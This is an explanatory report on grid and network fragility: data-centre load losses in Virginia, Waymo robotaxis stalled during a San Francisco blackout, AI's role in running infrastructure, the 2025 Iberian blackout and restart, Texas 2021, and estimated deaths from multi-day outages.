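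Protective equipment switched the line off within a few hundredths of a second. Automatic equipment then tried to reconnect it, which often works on overhead lines because many faults, such as those caused by lightning, last only an instant. This fault persisted, so every attempt caused another short circuit. The original fault and the attempts from both ends of the line produced six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each dip cut nearby voltage to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal, but together they lasted only about a third of a second.

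Batteries in a data centre take over when the grid voltage dips, and they last long enough for a generator to start if the power stays off. In many designs, the site returns to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Other sites use a flywheel and a diesel engine, and staff usually have to reconnect these sites to the grid by hand.

Some sites also counted the dips. They typically switched to backup power after three within a minute and stayed on it until staff reconnected them to the grid. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this "3 strikes you're out". When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid for hours, although the utility's equipment had not disconnected any of it.

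The counting rule is sensible for a single site, because three dips in a minute may mean that the grid is about to fail, and losing one data centre has little effect on a large grid. But *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) reports that about 70 data centres disconnected that evening. This was a common-mode failure, because the sites experienced the same dips and many had similar settings. A site set to disconnect only after a seventh dip would have stayed connected.

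### Why a grid has trouble losing demand

When demand disappears, turbines keep driving their generators with the same force for a while. The generators have less load to resist them, so they speed up and the grid's frequency rises. The opposite happened in Italy in 2003, when the country lost its imports and the frequency fell. Automatic controls reduce the turbines' output, but machines already at their minimum cannot go lower, according to POWER Magazine.

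Voltage rises when a large load suddenly disconnects. Heavily loaded lines lose voltage along their length, so grid operators use capacitors, devices that raise it again. When the load disappears, the lines lose less voltage, but the capacitors keep raising it. An operator or an automatic switch has to disconnect them before the high voltage damages equipment or makes more of it shut down.

Frequency is nearly the same across an interconnected grid, whereas voltage varies from place to place. A cluster of data centres can therefore cause a serious local voltage problem even on a grid large enough to absorb the change in frequency. When demand fell suddenly in July 2024, frequency rose from 60 hertz to only 60.047 and recovered in about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7 per cent above nominal, and operators switched off capacitors to lower it. NERC judged that neither rise was dangerous. It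 was more concerned about the future, because planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station but not for losing so much demand at once.

The load can also cause trouble when it returns. If dozens of sites reconnect at once, power stations that have just reduced their output must quickly raise it again. NERC therefore advised grid operators to agree with large customers on how fast they may reconnect.

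### A larger loss in July 2026

About 40 data centres disconnected from the same part of the grid in February 2025, again removing roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand. A much larger loss followed at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings from PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, and Dominion Energy, the local utility. A conductor had pulled out of an overheated joint, apparently because someone had not tightened the bolts properly. Demand in Dominion's area fell by about 3,870 megawatts, or 22 per cent, in roughly a minute.

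The data centres disconnected from the grid in two waves. Dominion recorded a loss of 2,970 megawatts of demand at 07:56:33 and another 1,099 megawatts at 07:57:40. PJM attributes the second wave to the high voltage caused by the first. If that is right, a common-mode failure had turned into a cascade.

Dominion's timeline allows another explanation for the second wave. Equipment at the two ends of the broken line last tried to reconnect it 15 and 10 seconds before that wave. Those attempts probably caused new voltage dips, and some sites may have disconnected because their equipment had then counted too many dips. Recordings from inside the data centres could show whether high voltage or another dip made each site switch.

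PJM brought the imbalance back within its permitted limit in nine minutes, well under the 30 that the rules allow, and the data centres returned within half an hour. The frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz. PJM reported in August that the grid had not suffered significant reliability effects. In November, when asking for new rules, it described the recent losses as "serious threats to the reliability and safety of the grid". Both statements can be true, because a grid can come through an event with little margin. To find out how much margin it had, engineers would need to simulate a larger loss, or the same loss at a time of low demand when more generators were already near their minimum output.

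PJM has dealt with a similar problem before. The electronics that connect wind and solar farms to the grid were also set to disconnect during minor disturbances, and in 2019 PJM and its members approved voluntary guidelines for them.

### What the new rules require

Ride-through is the ability to stay connected to the grid through a disturbance. During the July 2026 event, none of NERC's mandatory standards applied to data centres.

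In May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, after responses to an earlier alert showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for data centres. EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* lists actions that include better computer models of data centres, recurring stability studies, on-site fault recorders and coordinated protection settings. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes seven actions that companies "must implement". But Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains that the actions are not mandatory standards and that companies face no penalty for ignoring them. Companies did have to answer 33 questions about the actions.

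Six days before the July event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which must approve NERC's standards, ordered NERC to file enforceable standards by 31 December (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the drafts passed their final industry ballot in October. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC submitted a proposal to FERC in November.

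These first standards deal with the information that data centres must supply, the studies that come before connection, communication with grid operators and the coordination of protection. They set no minimum for ride-through, which NERC expects to add in 2027. Regional grid operators and utilities have moved faster, but their rules differ. Egan and Choi (2026), in *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements*, compared them in September:

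| Organisation | Main requirement | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dominion (Virginia) | Stay connected through at least six reconnection attempts of 50–70 milliseconds each | In force |
| AEP (another utility in PJM's area) | Stay connected through at least two voltage excursions in a row | In force |
| ERCOT (Texas) | Return to 90% of earlier demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering | Approved, but exempts many sites that were operating or had signed agreements before mid-November 2025 |
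| MISO (central United States) | The same within one second | Draft |
| PJM | The same within two seconds | Draft |

Dominion's requirement closely matches the six dips of July 2024. A site that disconnects after three dips would fail that requirement but could still meet AEP's. PJM's September draft set how deep and how long a dip had to be before a site could disconnect, but Egan and Choi's presentation of the draft gave no number of dips. Most of the 2024 loss came from sites that counted dips and disconnected after a set number.

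PJM filed its proposal with FERC on 16 November and asked for a start date of 16 January 2027. New sites would have to comply before connecting, and existing ones would have a year (PJM, 2026). Including existing sites matters because PJM already serves about 10 gigawatts of large computing load, and those are the sites that disconnected. PJM says the rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if the data centres had followed them.

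Both NERC's standards and PJM's proposal apply to loads of 50 megawatts or more. The 70 data centres that withdrew from the grid in July 2024 averaged about 21 megawatts of demand, and the 40 that withdrew in February 2025 averaged about 38. NERC's draft definition allows several buildings to count as one site, so a campus of small data centres may still qualify. But if many of these data centres are separate sites, the rules could exclude a large part of the load that has caused trouble.

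Another dispute is over who should lose power first in a shortage. PJM wanted large new users without their own supply to be among the first disconnected. FERC rejected that part of the plan and left the decision to the states, but it allowed a register of large users, which began in October, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. Pennsylvania has since proposed a similar order of disconnection, which could become final at the end of January, according to CBS News' *Pennsylvania Utility Commission one step closer to increasing consumer protections*. Such load shedding is easier to plan for than what happened in Virginia, because the grid operator chooses when demand drops.

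### Robotaxis at dark traffic signals

A cautious rule that works for one machine can also cause trouble on the roads. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E contributed to a power cut affecting about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark, and driverless taxis run by Waymo, part of Google's parent company, Alphabet, stopped in the streets with their hazard lights flashing, some of them blocking junctions.

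Waymo published its explanation three days later. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. But the cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. The power cut caused a surge of these requests, the workers fell behind, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

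Such a delay can appear suddenly. Suppose 40 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 80 a minute. Almost no car waits long at 60 requests a minute, but at 120 the queue grows by 40 every minute. After ten minutes, 400 cars are waiting and a new request takes five minutes to reach a worker. Other robotaxis stuck behind a stationary one may then need help too, which would lengthen the queue further.

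Some observers suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo blamed the backlog of requests, which would have delayed the cars even on a perfect network, though poor connections could still have lengthened some waits. The company could settle the question by publishing when each car sent its request, when a worker received it and when the answer arrived.

The city's main concern was clearing the streets, and Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to come off the road. Waymo suspended the service that evening, had its cars pull over and brought them back to its depots in groups. It resumed rides the next day.

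Waymo then announced that it would give its cars information about power cuts, so that they would hesitate less at junctions where the traffic lights were out. It said the confirmation checks dated from its early deployment and no longer suited the size of its fleet. It also promised to revise its emergency plans and its training for firefighters and police. Fewer requests should shorten the queue, but the cars will then make more of these decisions without a person checking them. The change also does little for a car that needs human help and cannot reach anyone.

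### Where AI helps to run infrastructure

Data centres and robotaxis depend on the grid. The dependence would be mutual if the grid, or the water and telephone systems around it, could not work without AI. The relays and dip counters in Virginia do not count as AI, because they follow rules that engineers set in advance. The effect of a newer system's failure would depend on whether it makes forecasts, advises staff or controls equipment itself.

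Forecasting is well established. Britain's electricity system operator, for example, uses solar forecasts from the non-profit Open Climate Fix, whose software is trained on satellite images of clouds. If a forecast is wrong, controllers can see the actual output and call on reserve power, although a large error may use up much of it.

Other systems advise people, who then decide what to do. In 2025, California's grid operator announced a trial of generative AI that searches reports of equipment taken out of service, a job engineers had done by hand. The water utility in Washington, DC, has used image recognition to look for defects in video of its sewers. If either tool failed, staff could read the reports or watch the video themselves, as long as there were still enough people who knew how.

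Direct control is more common where the operator can limit what the software may do. Google announced in 2018 that an AI system was controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes, the system used sensor readings to calculate new settings, and the local control system checked them against safety limits before applying them. Staff could switch back to conventional controls. In 2025, Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud announced a system of AI agents to find faults in a mobile network and start correcting them.

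There is much less public evidence of AI switching high-voltage lines without a person's approval. The French grid operator RTE has organised competitions in which AI agents manage simulated power networks. Accounts of AI running drinking water treatment without human approval are also scarce. In December 2025, cyber security agencies from the United States, Australia and other countries advised operators of industrial equipment to keep people responsible for it, and warned against letting language models make safety decisions.

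### Faster correction and shared mistakes

Speed is the main argument for giving AI more control. In July 2026, 67 seconds passed between the two waves of lost demand, too little time for a person to work out what was happening and respond. Software that detected the first wave might have switched off capacitors across the area before high voltage caused more sites to disconnect. Automatic switches already did part of this without AI. AI's advantage would be anticipating the problem, for example by learning which data centres disconnect after three voltage dips and warning operators how much demand a single fault could remove.

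In Italy in 2003, such software might have recommended stopping the pumps as soon as the first Swiss line failed. It would have needed more live data from the Swiss grid and an operator who trusted the software enough to act.

AI can make separate grid operators fail together. Suppose ten neighbouring operators each forecast the next day's solar output, with a typical error of 500 megawatts. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical combined error is about 1,600 megawatts. If all ten use the same model and err in the same direction, the combined error is typically 5,000 megawatts. Using separate models only partly reduces this risk, because the same unexpected bank of cloud can cause errors in all their forecasts.

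A tool that runs in a distant data centre also needs electricity and telecommunications to reach the control room, so it may be unavailable in an emergency, when controllers most want it. The Virginia data centres had backup generators, so a power disturbance alone would not necessarily stop such a tool. A faulty software update or a broken network connection could stop it even while the grid was healthy. As with any lost data connection, the harm would then depend on what the equipment did without the tool's instructions.

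There is too little evidence from real operation to show which effect is larger. Companies tend to announce pilots and report energy savings or faster repairs, but these figures are of little use for judging rare, large failures. A useful comparison would count the faults an AI system caught before staff did, its false alarms, and the faults it caused. Operators could also switch the system off during a planned exercise and measure how long staff took to regain control without it.

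## Spain and Portugal 2025: a national grid collapses and restarts

On 28 April 2025, the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds. In Spain, high voltage disconnected one group of power stations after another, faster than anyone could respond. More than 50 million people lost electricity, and Spain did not restore its whole transmission grid until 4 a.m. the next day. Voltage also rose in Virginia when data centres disconnected there, but that grid recovered within minutes.

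The main record of the blackout is *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), written by 49 experts convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The report describes the event as Europe's first blackout caused by excessive voltage.

### From oscillation to collapse

At noon, wind and solar plants were producing about 70 per cent of Spain's electricity, mostly in the south-west. Only ten conventional power stations, fewer than usual, were continuously adjusting to steady the voltage, and few of them were in the south.

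Between 12:03 and 12:08, power and voltage on the Iberian Peninsula swung about 0.6 times a second. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) attributes this to faulty controls at an unnamed solar plant. A slower swing followed from 12:19 to 12:22, with Iberia and eastern Europe swinging in opposite directions. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by reducing Spain's electricity exports and reconnecting power lines. Both measures reduced the load on each line, which raised the voltage.

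The voltage was still within its limits at 12:32. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* give the sequence that followed:

| Spanish time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises quickly; large renewable plants cut output by about 500 megawatts and small ones by 208 |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 megawatts |
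| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Iberian generators begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe; automatic load shedding starts |
| 12:33:20 | The link to Morocco disconnects |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
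| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the Iberian grid collapses |

The direct-current link made the shortage slightly worse, because its controls kept exporting a fixed amount of power to France until the end.

### Why each disconnection raised the voltage

An alternating-current grid carries active power, which turns motors and heats ovens, and reactive power, which flows back and forth to sustain the electric and magnetic fields in equipment. Supplying reactive power at a point on the grid raises the voltage there, and absorbing it lowers the voltage.

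A power line produces a nearly constant amount of reactive power and absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current. If a line produces 100 units and absorbs 80, it has a surplus of 20. If the current then falls by a quarter, the line absorbs only 45 units and the surplus rises to 55. Reducing exports lowered the current in the lines, so the surplus grew and pushed the voltage up.

Spain's renewable plants also absorbed reactive power, but in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so they absorbed less when they produced less. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) estimates that the 500-megawatt cut after 12:32 removed about 100 megavars of absorption (a megavar is a unit of reactive power). The plants connected through the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 megavars, and all of that absorption was lost when the transformer disconnected.

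Such a cascade spreads further when the plants' voltage limits are close together. Suppose three plants disconnect at 435, 437 and 439 kilovolts, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 3 kilovolts. When the voltage reaches 435, the first plant disconnects and the voltage rises to 438. The second plant then disconnects, which raises the voltage to 441 and disconnects the third. If the second and third plants could tolerate 440 kilovolts, the voltage would stop rising at 438 and only the first plant would disconnect.

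Spain had very little of this margin. Its rules allowed the main grid to reach 435 kilovolts, while other European countries kept to 420, and some generators had to stay connected only up to 435. Other generators disconnected below their required limits, in some cases instantly.

The main grid near Granada was at only 417.9 kilovolts when the transformer disconnected, so operators watching the main grid would have seen voltages within limits. The voltage was too high on the transformer's other side, which serves the local 220-kilovolt network. Albustami and Taha propose software that estimates the voltage at each plant's protection equipment. In their simulations, which used model grids rather than Spain's, it flagged every event that went on to disconnect a second plant.

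Load shedding did not stop the collapse and probably made the voltage problem worse. Losing the power stations had left the grid short of active power, so its frequency fell. Automatic equipment then disconnected pumps, followed by other customers, as in Italy in 2003. But those customers had also been absorbing reactive power, and without them the lines carried less current. Bialek concludes that this raised the voltage further, which disconnected more generators.

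The same defence had been enough in July 2021, when Iberia separated from the European grid for about an hour. ACER's *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022) records that some customers lost power but the system suffered no major damage.

### What the panel concluded and who disagrees

The panel found several causes and treated the failure of voltage control as the central one. In its simulations, more reserve equipment for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade. At 12:32, Spain was using only about 58 per cent of the capacity of its shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. Operators had disconnected some of these reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations briefly lowered the voltage. The reactors had to be switched by hand, and operators had no time to reconnect them.

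Several large conventional power stations also absorbed or supplied the required reactive power less than 75 per cent of the time, and faced no financial penalty for falling short.

Early accounts put more weight on inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency. *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025) noted within weeks of the blackout that Spain's high share of solar power had left it with little inertia. The panel later simulated much higher inertia and found that Iberia would still have lost synchronism with the European grid. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes this finding to argue against those who blame renewable energy.

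Bialek points out that Portugal required wind and solar plants to help control voltage automatically and had no voltage problem of its own. No Portuguese generator disconnected before 12:33:18. Portugal was also farther from the trouble, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the rules for renewable plants mattered more than their number. Spain's rules left dynamic voltage control to conventional stations. According to Grid Strategies' *A review of reports on Spanish blackout causes and solutions*, the Spanish government and the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, both recommended changing those rules.

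There was less agreement about who was at fault. In its June 2025 report, Red Eléctrica stressed that conventional power stations had a duty to regulate voltage whatever their output. A government committee supported part of this case. According to Balkan Green Energy News, it found that several units had responded poorly, some had produced reactive power when they should have absorbed it, and some plants had disconnected too early. But the government criticised Red Eléctrica for not replacing a power station that had become unavailable the evening before.

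Critics in the energy industry put more of the blame on the operator, Red Eléctrica. Strategic Energy quotes one expert, Jorge Antonio González Sánchez, who said the operator had "failed to anticipate or adequately correct the issue in time" and had too few thermal plants running. On the first anniversary of the blackout, Red Eléctrica (2026) maintained that it had not failed and that the official reports had confirmed its account. That claim goes further than the findings of the panel, which counted the slow, manual reactors among the causes and declined to assign liability to anyone.

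The regulator, CNMC (2026), concluded that the rules and tools available that day were enough to guarantee supply. CNMC oversees those rules, so it has an interest in finding them adequate. According to Bialek, CNMC opened proceedings in April 2026 against Red Eléctrica for alleged "very serious" infringements and against power companies for alleged "serious" ones.

Better data might narrow the dispute. When the panel published its factual report in October 2025, several Spanish distributors and power companies had still not supplied all the data it needed, and the panel could not explain most of the disconnections in the last seconds before the collapse.

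### Sixteen hours, service by service

Some services stopped as soon as the power failed. Others ran on batteries and generators until these gave out. The table combines grid records, measurements from Cloudflare's *How the April 28, 2025, power outage in Portugal and Spain* (2025), restart times from Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), and the accounts already mentioned.

| Spanish time | Electricity | Internet |
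|---|---|---|
| 12:33 | Spain and Portugal go dark | Traffic falls by about 60% in Spain and 50% in Portugal |
| 13:30 | France is feeding a line into Catalonia | Mobile networks still work in Lisbon |
| 14:00 | | Traffic drops sharply at Orange Maroc, a Moroccan provider |
| 15:30 | Eight separate areas of Spain are running on their own | |
| 17:00 | Parts of ten Spanish regions have power | Orange Maroc goes down completely |
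| 17:30 | | Traffic is about 80% below normal in Spain and 90% in Portugal |
| 18:00 | | More Portuguese networks start to drop off the internet |
| 18:36 | A line from Spain links Portugal to the European grid | |
| 23:00 | Spain is meeting about half its demand | |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is complete | |
| 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is complete | |

Most people lost the internet because their own equipment had no power, while the networks that join providers together kept running. Hohlfeld, in *When the Lights Went Out*, reports that traffic at four large Iberian exchange points settled at normal nighttime levels. Aben and de Kock (2025), in *How RIS Saw the Iberian Power Outage*, found no significant change in the connections they use to monitor internet routes.

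When home connections failed, people switched to their phones. On one Portuguese mobile network, traffic more than doubled after the power went out, then fell over the following hours to about half its usual level. The masts have batteries, but recharging them during a long blackout requires a generator. INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula* counts about two dozen mobile generators in Portugal, where operators have more than 13,000 5G base stations. Observador (2025) reported that operators switched off 5G as generators failed. They probably did this to save power for basic calls, which would make it an example of graceful degradation.

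Portugal's emergency number was hard to reach from fixed lines but worked wherever at least one mobile network was available, according to Lusa's *Anacom calls for better public warning in future blackouts* (2025). Spain now plans to require four hours of mobile coverage in a blackout, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Óscar López anuncia que el Gobierno obligará a mantener la cobertura móvil* (2026). Four hours is a quarter of the duration of the longest outages in 2025.

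Some generators failed before their fuel ran out. Hohlfeld describes a large data centre where diesel generators began to fail some hours into the blackout. Their failure disrupted global internet routing more than the blackout itself had. Shreedhar and colleagues note that the effects also reached Morocco and Angola, whose networks connected to the rest of the internet partly through Iberia.

Electric trains stopped where they were and traffic signals went dark. Airlines cancelled 348 flights at Lisbon airport, according to Review Energy's *Portugal’s critical sectors adopt renewable solutions in post-blackout recovery*. A Cloudflare employee in Lisbon recalled in Cloudflare's *Internet disruptions* that shops could accept only cash. Hospitals switched to generators and postponed planned operations. Water kept flowing where gravity could deliver it from a tank or reservoir, but buildings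 that depended on electric pumps could lose pressure.

### How a dead grid restarts

Most large power stations need electricity to start, because pumps, fans and control systems have to run before the generator does. Restarting a collapsed grid, called a black start, therefore begins with the few stations that can start without outside power. A hydroelectric station, for example, can open its water gates with a battery or a small diesel engine. Controllers disconnect most customers before the station starts, because it would stall if it had to supply a whole region at once.

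The station then energises one line and a nearby substation. Because the line carries almost no current, it produces more reactive power than it absorbs, and operators have to keep its voltage from rising too far. They connect customers in small blocks and raise the station's output to match. They also send power to larger stations so those can start.

A small grid has little room for error. Suppose an isolated grid, which engineers call an island, is supplying 50 megawatts when controllers connect a district that normally uses 5. The district's refrigerators and pumps have all been off for hours and start together, so it draws 10. The station must suddenly produce a fifth more power or the frequency will fall, perhaps far enough to shut the island down. On a grid supplying 5,000 megawatts, the same district would add only 0.2 per cent to the load.

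Rooftop solar complicates this because it may reconnect by itself a few minutes after the power returns, so a district that was using electricity may begin to supply it. The panel named uncontrolled renewable generation as one reason islands were hard to keep stable.

Operators can join two islands once both are steady. Before connecting them, they match the voltage and frequency on both sides and wait until the two alternating currents are in step. A safety device kept the Swiss line disconnected in 2003 because the two sides were not in step. The combined island can take on larger blocks of demand, so the restart speeds up.

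Several of Spain's restart attempts failed, including those in Galicia, Toledo and Andalusia, and those areas had to wait for power from their neighbours. Portugal started a 990-megawatt gas plant in the north, which it keeps only as a reserve, and a hydroelectric station farther south. The four nuclear reactors that had been running in Spain had shut down safely and could not help, and their cooling systems needed emergency generators.

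### Help from France and Morocco

France eventually sent Spain up to 2,000 megawatts, and Morocco sent 900. Together this was only about 11 per cent of the demand Spain had lost, but it was useful mainly because it was steady. France was still connected to the continental European grid, which is so large that adding a Catalan town hardly changes its frequency. Controllers in the north-east could therefore reconnect customers without first building up an isolated local grid, and extend the supply towards regions where black starts had failed.

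If France and Morocco had also lost power, Spain would have had to restart using only the islands that worked. Regions that failed to restart on their own would have waited until one of those islands was strong enough to supply them. Spain could still have restarted, since it had eight islands running within three hours, but it would have taken longer, and the batteries at substations and telephone masts would have kept draining.

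Restarting a grid depends on communications because a controller has to tell a power station to raise its output just before a substation connects more customers. If the call does not get through, the controller must wait or risk losing the island. In Spain and Portugal, the transmission operators' own voice systems worked, but those of some distributors and power stations failed, which slowed the restart. The panel recommended that all of them have communications that last at least 24 hours and do not depend on public networks, though a blackout across several countries could last longer.

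### Texas, February 2021

The Texas grid came within minutes of total collapse in February 2021, and operators prevented it by deliberately cutting off customers. The grid's links to its neighbours can carry little more than 1,000 megawatts, so operators would have had almost no outside help with a black start.

In the early hours of 15 February, extreme cold in Texas was driving up demand while power stations froze or ran short of fuel. The grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz, fell below 59.4. If it stayed there for nine minutes, generators could disconnect to protect themselves, and losing them would probably have brought down the rest of the grid. ERCOT, the grid operator, ordered local utilities to disconnect customers in stages, reaching about 10,500 megawatts of demand by around 2 a.m. The frequency fell as low as 59.302 hertz and recovered to above 59.4 after four minutes and 23 seconds.

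Load shedding worked in Texas because the grid was short of power and the operators had time to act. In Spain, only 27 seconds passed between the loss of the Granada transformer and the final collapse, and disconnecting customers raised the voltage when it was already too high.

The Texas grid kept running, but the shortage lasted for days. At the worst point, utilities had disconnected about 20,000 megawatts of demand. They had planned to rotate the cuts so that nobody lost power for long. But so many circuits served hospitals and other protected users that too few were left to rotate, and some homes stayed dark and freezing for days. People died in Texas, as they did in the Iberian blackout.

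Some of the cuts also reduced the supply of electricity. Many Texan power stations burn gas, and the wells, processing plants and compressors that deliver it often run on electricity. When utilities cut power to those facilities, less gas reached the power stations, which worsened the shortage the cuts were meant to relieve.

This loop made the emergency worse but did not start it. Gas production had begun to fall before the first cuts, as wells and equipment froze. In their joint inquiry, FERC and NERC found that frozen equipment at power stations was the largest cause of lost generation, and fuel problems were the second largest. They also found that most gas production and processing facilities were missing from the utilities' lists of critical customers, often because their owners had never asked for protection.

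## How many people three days without networks would kill

Judging by the blackouts researchers have measured, a three-day worldwide failure of electricity and communications would probably cause tens or hundreds of thousands of extra deaths. The main reason to fear a higher toll is drinking water in large cities.

If a network collapse stopped only telephones and the internet, heating, water pumps and hospital equipment would mostly keep working, and far fewer people would die than if the power failed too. The estimates below assume that the power also fails, and they exclude outages that last for months.

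### Causes of death, hour by hour

Failed emergency calls would cause some of the first deaths, because a person having a heart attack needs help within minutes. On 18 September 2025, an upgrade by the Australian telephone company Optus and its contractor Nokia shut down key equipment without redirecting calls, RNZ (2025) reported. The failure lasted almost 14 hours and affected two states, plus the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025). Information Age reported that about 75 per cent of more than 600 emergency calls failed.

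Early reports linked the Optus outage to four deaths. Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025), published after an independent review, links two deaths to calls that did not connect. An ambulance might not have saved either person.

If two deaths is the right count, about one failed call in 225 ended in a death. At that rate, everyone on Earth would have to make about 27 failed calls in three days for a billion people to die. The rate could be higher in a total collapse, because nobody could borrow a phone on a working network, but it would have to be enormously higher to bring the toll near a billion.

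Home medical equipment begins to fail within hours as its batteries run down. The NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health* found that 7.6 per cent of New York households include someone who uses such equipment. A ventilator keeps a person alive from minute to minute, while a nebuliser for asthma may not be needed that day. *Effects of the August 2003 Blackout on the New York City Healthcare*, by Prezant, Clair and colleagues, found a significant rise in ambulance calls and hospital visits for breathing and heart problems, and attributed the rise to failed breathing devices.

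On the first night, people light candles, cook on barbecues indoors or run generators in garages. Burning fuel in a closed space produces carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas with no smell. Fires and carbon monoxide account for four of the eight deaths officials reported from the Iberian blackout, according to *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026).

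Heat and cold usually take longer to kill, because buildings warm and cool slowly. In *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk*, Stone, Gronlund and colleagues (2023) simulated five-day heat waves in Atlanta, Detroit and Phoenix, with power cut to every home for 48 hours and then gradually restored. In Phoenix, the average temperature residents experienced rose from 26.3 to 32.7 °C. Heat deaths more than doubled in all three cities. Stone and colleagues assumed everyone stayed at home, so the real toll could be lower if people found somewhere cooler.

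Missed treatment becomes more dangerous by the second and third days. People with kidney failure usually need dialysis three times a week, so most would miss at least one session. If every patient collects a thirty-day supply of medicine and the collection dates are spread evenly, a tenth of them will run out during a three-day pharmacy closure. Missing a blood-pressure tablet for a day or two rarely kills anyone, but a person with type 1 diabetes who has no insulin can become critically ill in that time.

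### How long backup supplies last

The German parliament's office of technology assessment examined a blackout that covered several federal states for at least two weeks. The resulting study, published in 2011, is Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, in *What happens during a blackout*. It describes the following limits:

| Service | How long it lasts without grid power |
|---|---|
| Fixed telephones | Home equipment fails at once, followed by local exchanges |
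| Mobile masts | Overloaded within minutes, or out of backup power soon afterwards |
| Water supply | Storage and emergency power cover a few hours at most |
| Hospitals | Reduced operation on generators, for as long as fuel arrives |
| Federal government's own networks | Two to three days |
| Food warehouses | Only a few have emergency power for more than two days |

Many hospitals hold enough generator fuel for a day or more, but may need a delivery to last three days. Petrol stations need electricity to pump fuel, so it becomes scarce just as more generators need it. Spain's plan to maintain mobile coverage for four hours would cover only a small part of the three days.

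Petermann and colleagues found that the health service's ability to function declines markedly after 24 hours. Dialysis centres and nursing homes then have to move at least some patients to hospitals that still have power. The researchers expected a disaster by the end of the first week, in which very large numbers of people would die or suffer damage to their health. A three-day outage would therefore be much more dangerous than a one-day outage, but it would end before the worst of this scenario.

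The study relies on a reasoned scenario rather than measurements because the recent blackouts available to examine had lasted no more than a week. A German government risk analysis published in January 2025 called the country's grid "one of the safest and most stable in the world" (quoted in Euronews, 2025). A stable grid makes a long blackout less likely, but it doesn't reduce the harm if one happens.

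### Official counts and excess deaths

An official count includes only deaths that someone has traced to the event. Excess deaths are those above the number expected for the period had the event not happened. They include deaths that officials missed, such as that of a man whose heart failed as he climbed twenty floors because the lift had stopped. But the estimate is also affected by chance variation and by anything else unusual that happened at the same time.

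The blackout of August 2003 left New York without full power for a little over a day. In *Lights out*, Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated its effect on deaths using a statistical model of daily records from 1987 to 2005, adjusting for weather, season, day of the week and long-term trends. Accidental deaths rose by 122 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 28 to 287) and other deaths by 25 per cent (12 to 41).

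That amounted to about 90 excess deaths, which *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* reports as a 28 per cent increase. Anderson and Bell found no dip in deaths afterwards, and the risk of death stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August. A dip would be expected if the blackout had only hastened deaths that would have occurred within days.

In Texas, the official count for the winter storm of February 2021 is 246. The Texas Department of State Health Services (2021) included a death only if a medical certifier had verified the connection. Svitek (2022) reports that the department classified 148 of the deaths as direct, 92 as indirect and six as possible. Causes of death, as listed by Insurance Journal (2022), were:

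| Cause | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Cold | 161 |
| Existing illness made worse, including by interrupted dialysis or oxygen | 25 |
| Dangerous roads | 22 |
| Carbon monoxide | 19 |
| Fire | 10 |
| Falls and other injuries | 9 |

BuzzFeed News (2021) estimated 702 excess deaths in Texas in the week ending 20 February alone, with a range of 426 to 978. It predicted normal weekly deaths from 2015 to 2019 figures and subtracted deaths from COVID-19. This method cannot separate deaths caused by the power cuts from those caused by the cold and ice. However, neighbouring states that had the storm without widespread outages had no such spike, according to KUT (2021). This suggests that power loss was a major cause, although the storm may also have been harder on Texans in other ways.

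The same method showed no clear excess deaths from Hurricane Harvey, which killed just over 100 people in Texas in 2017. A disaster can therefore kill a hundred people in a large state without visibly raising the state's weekly death count.

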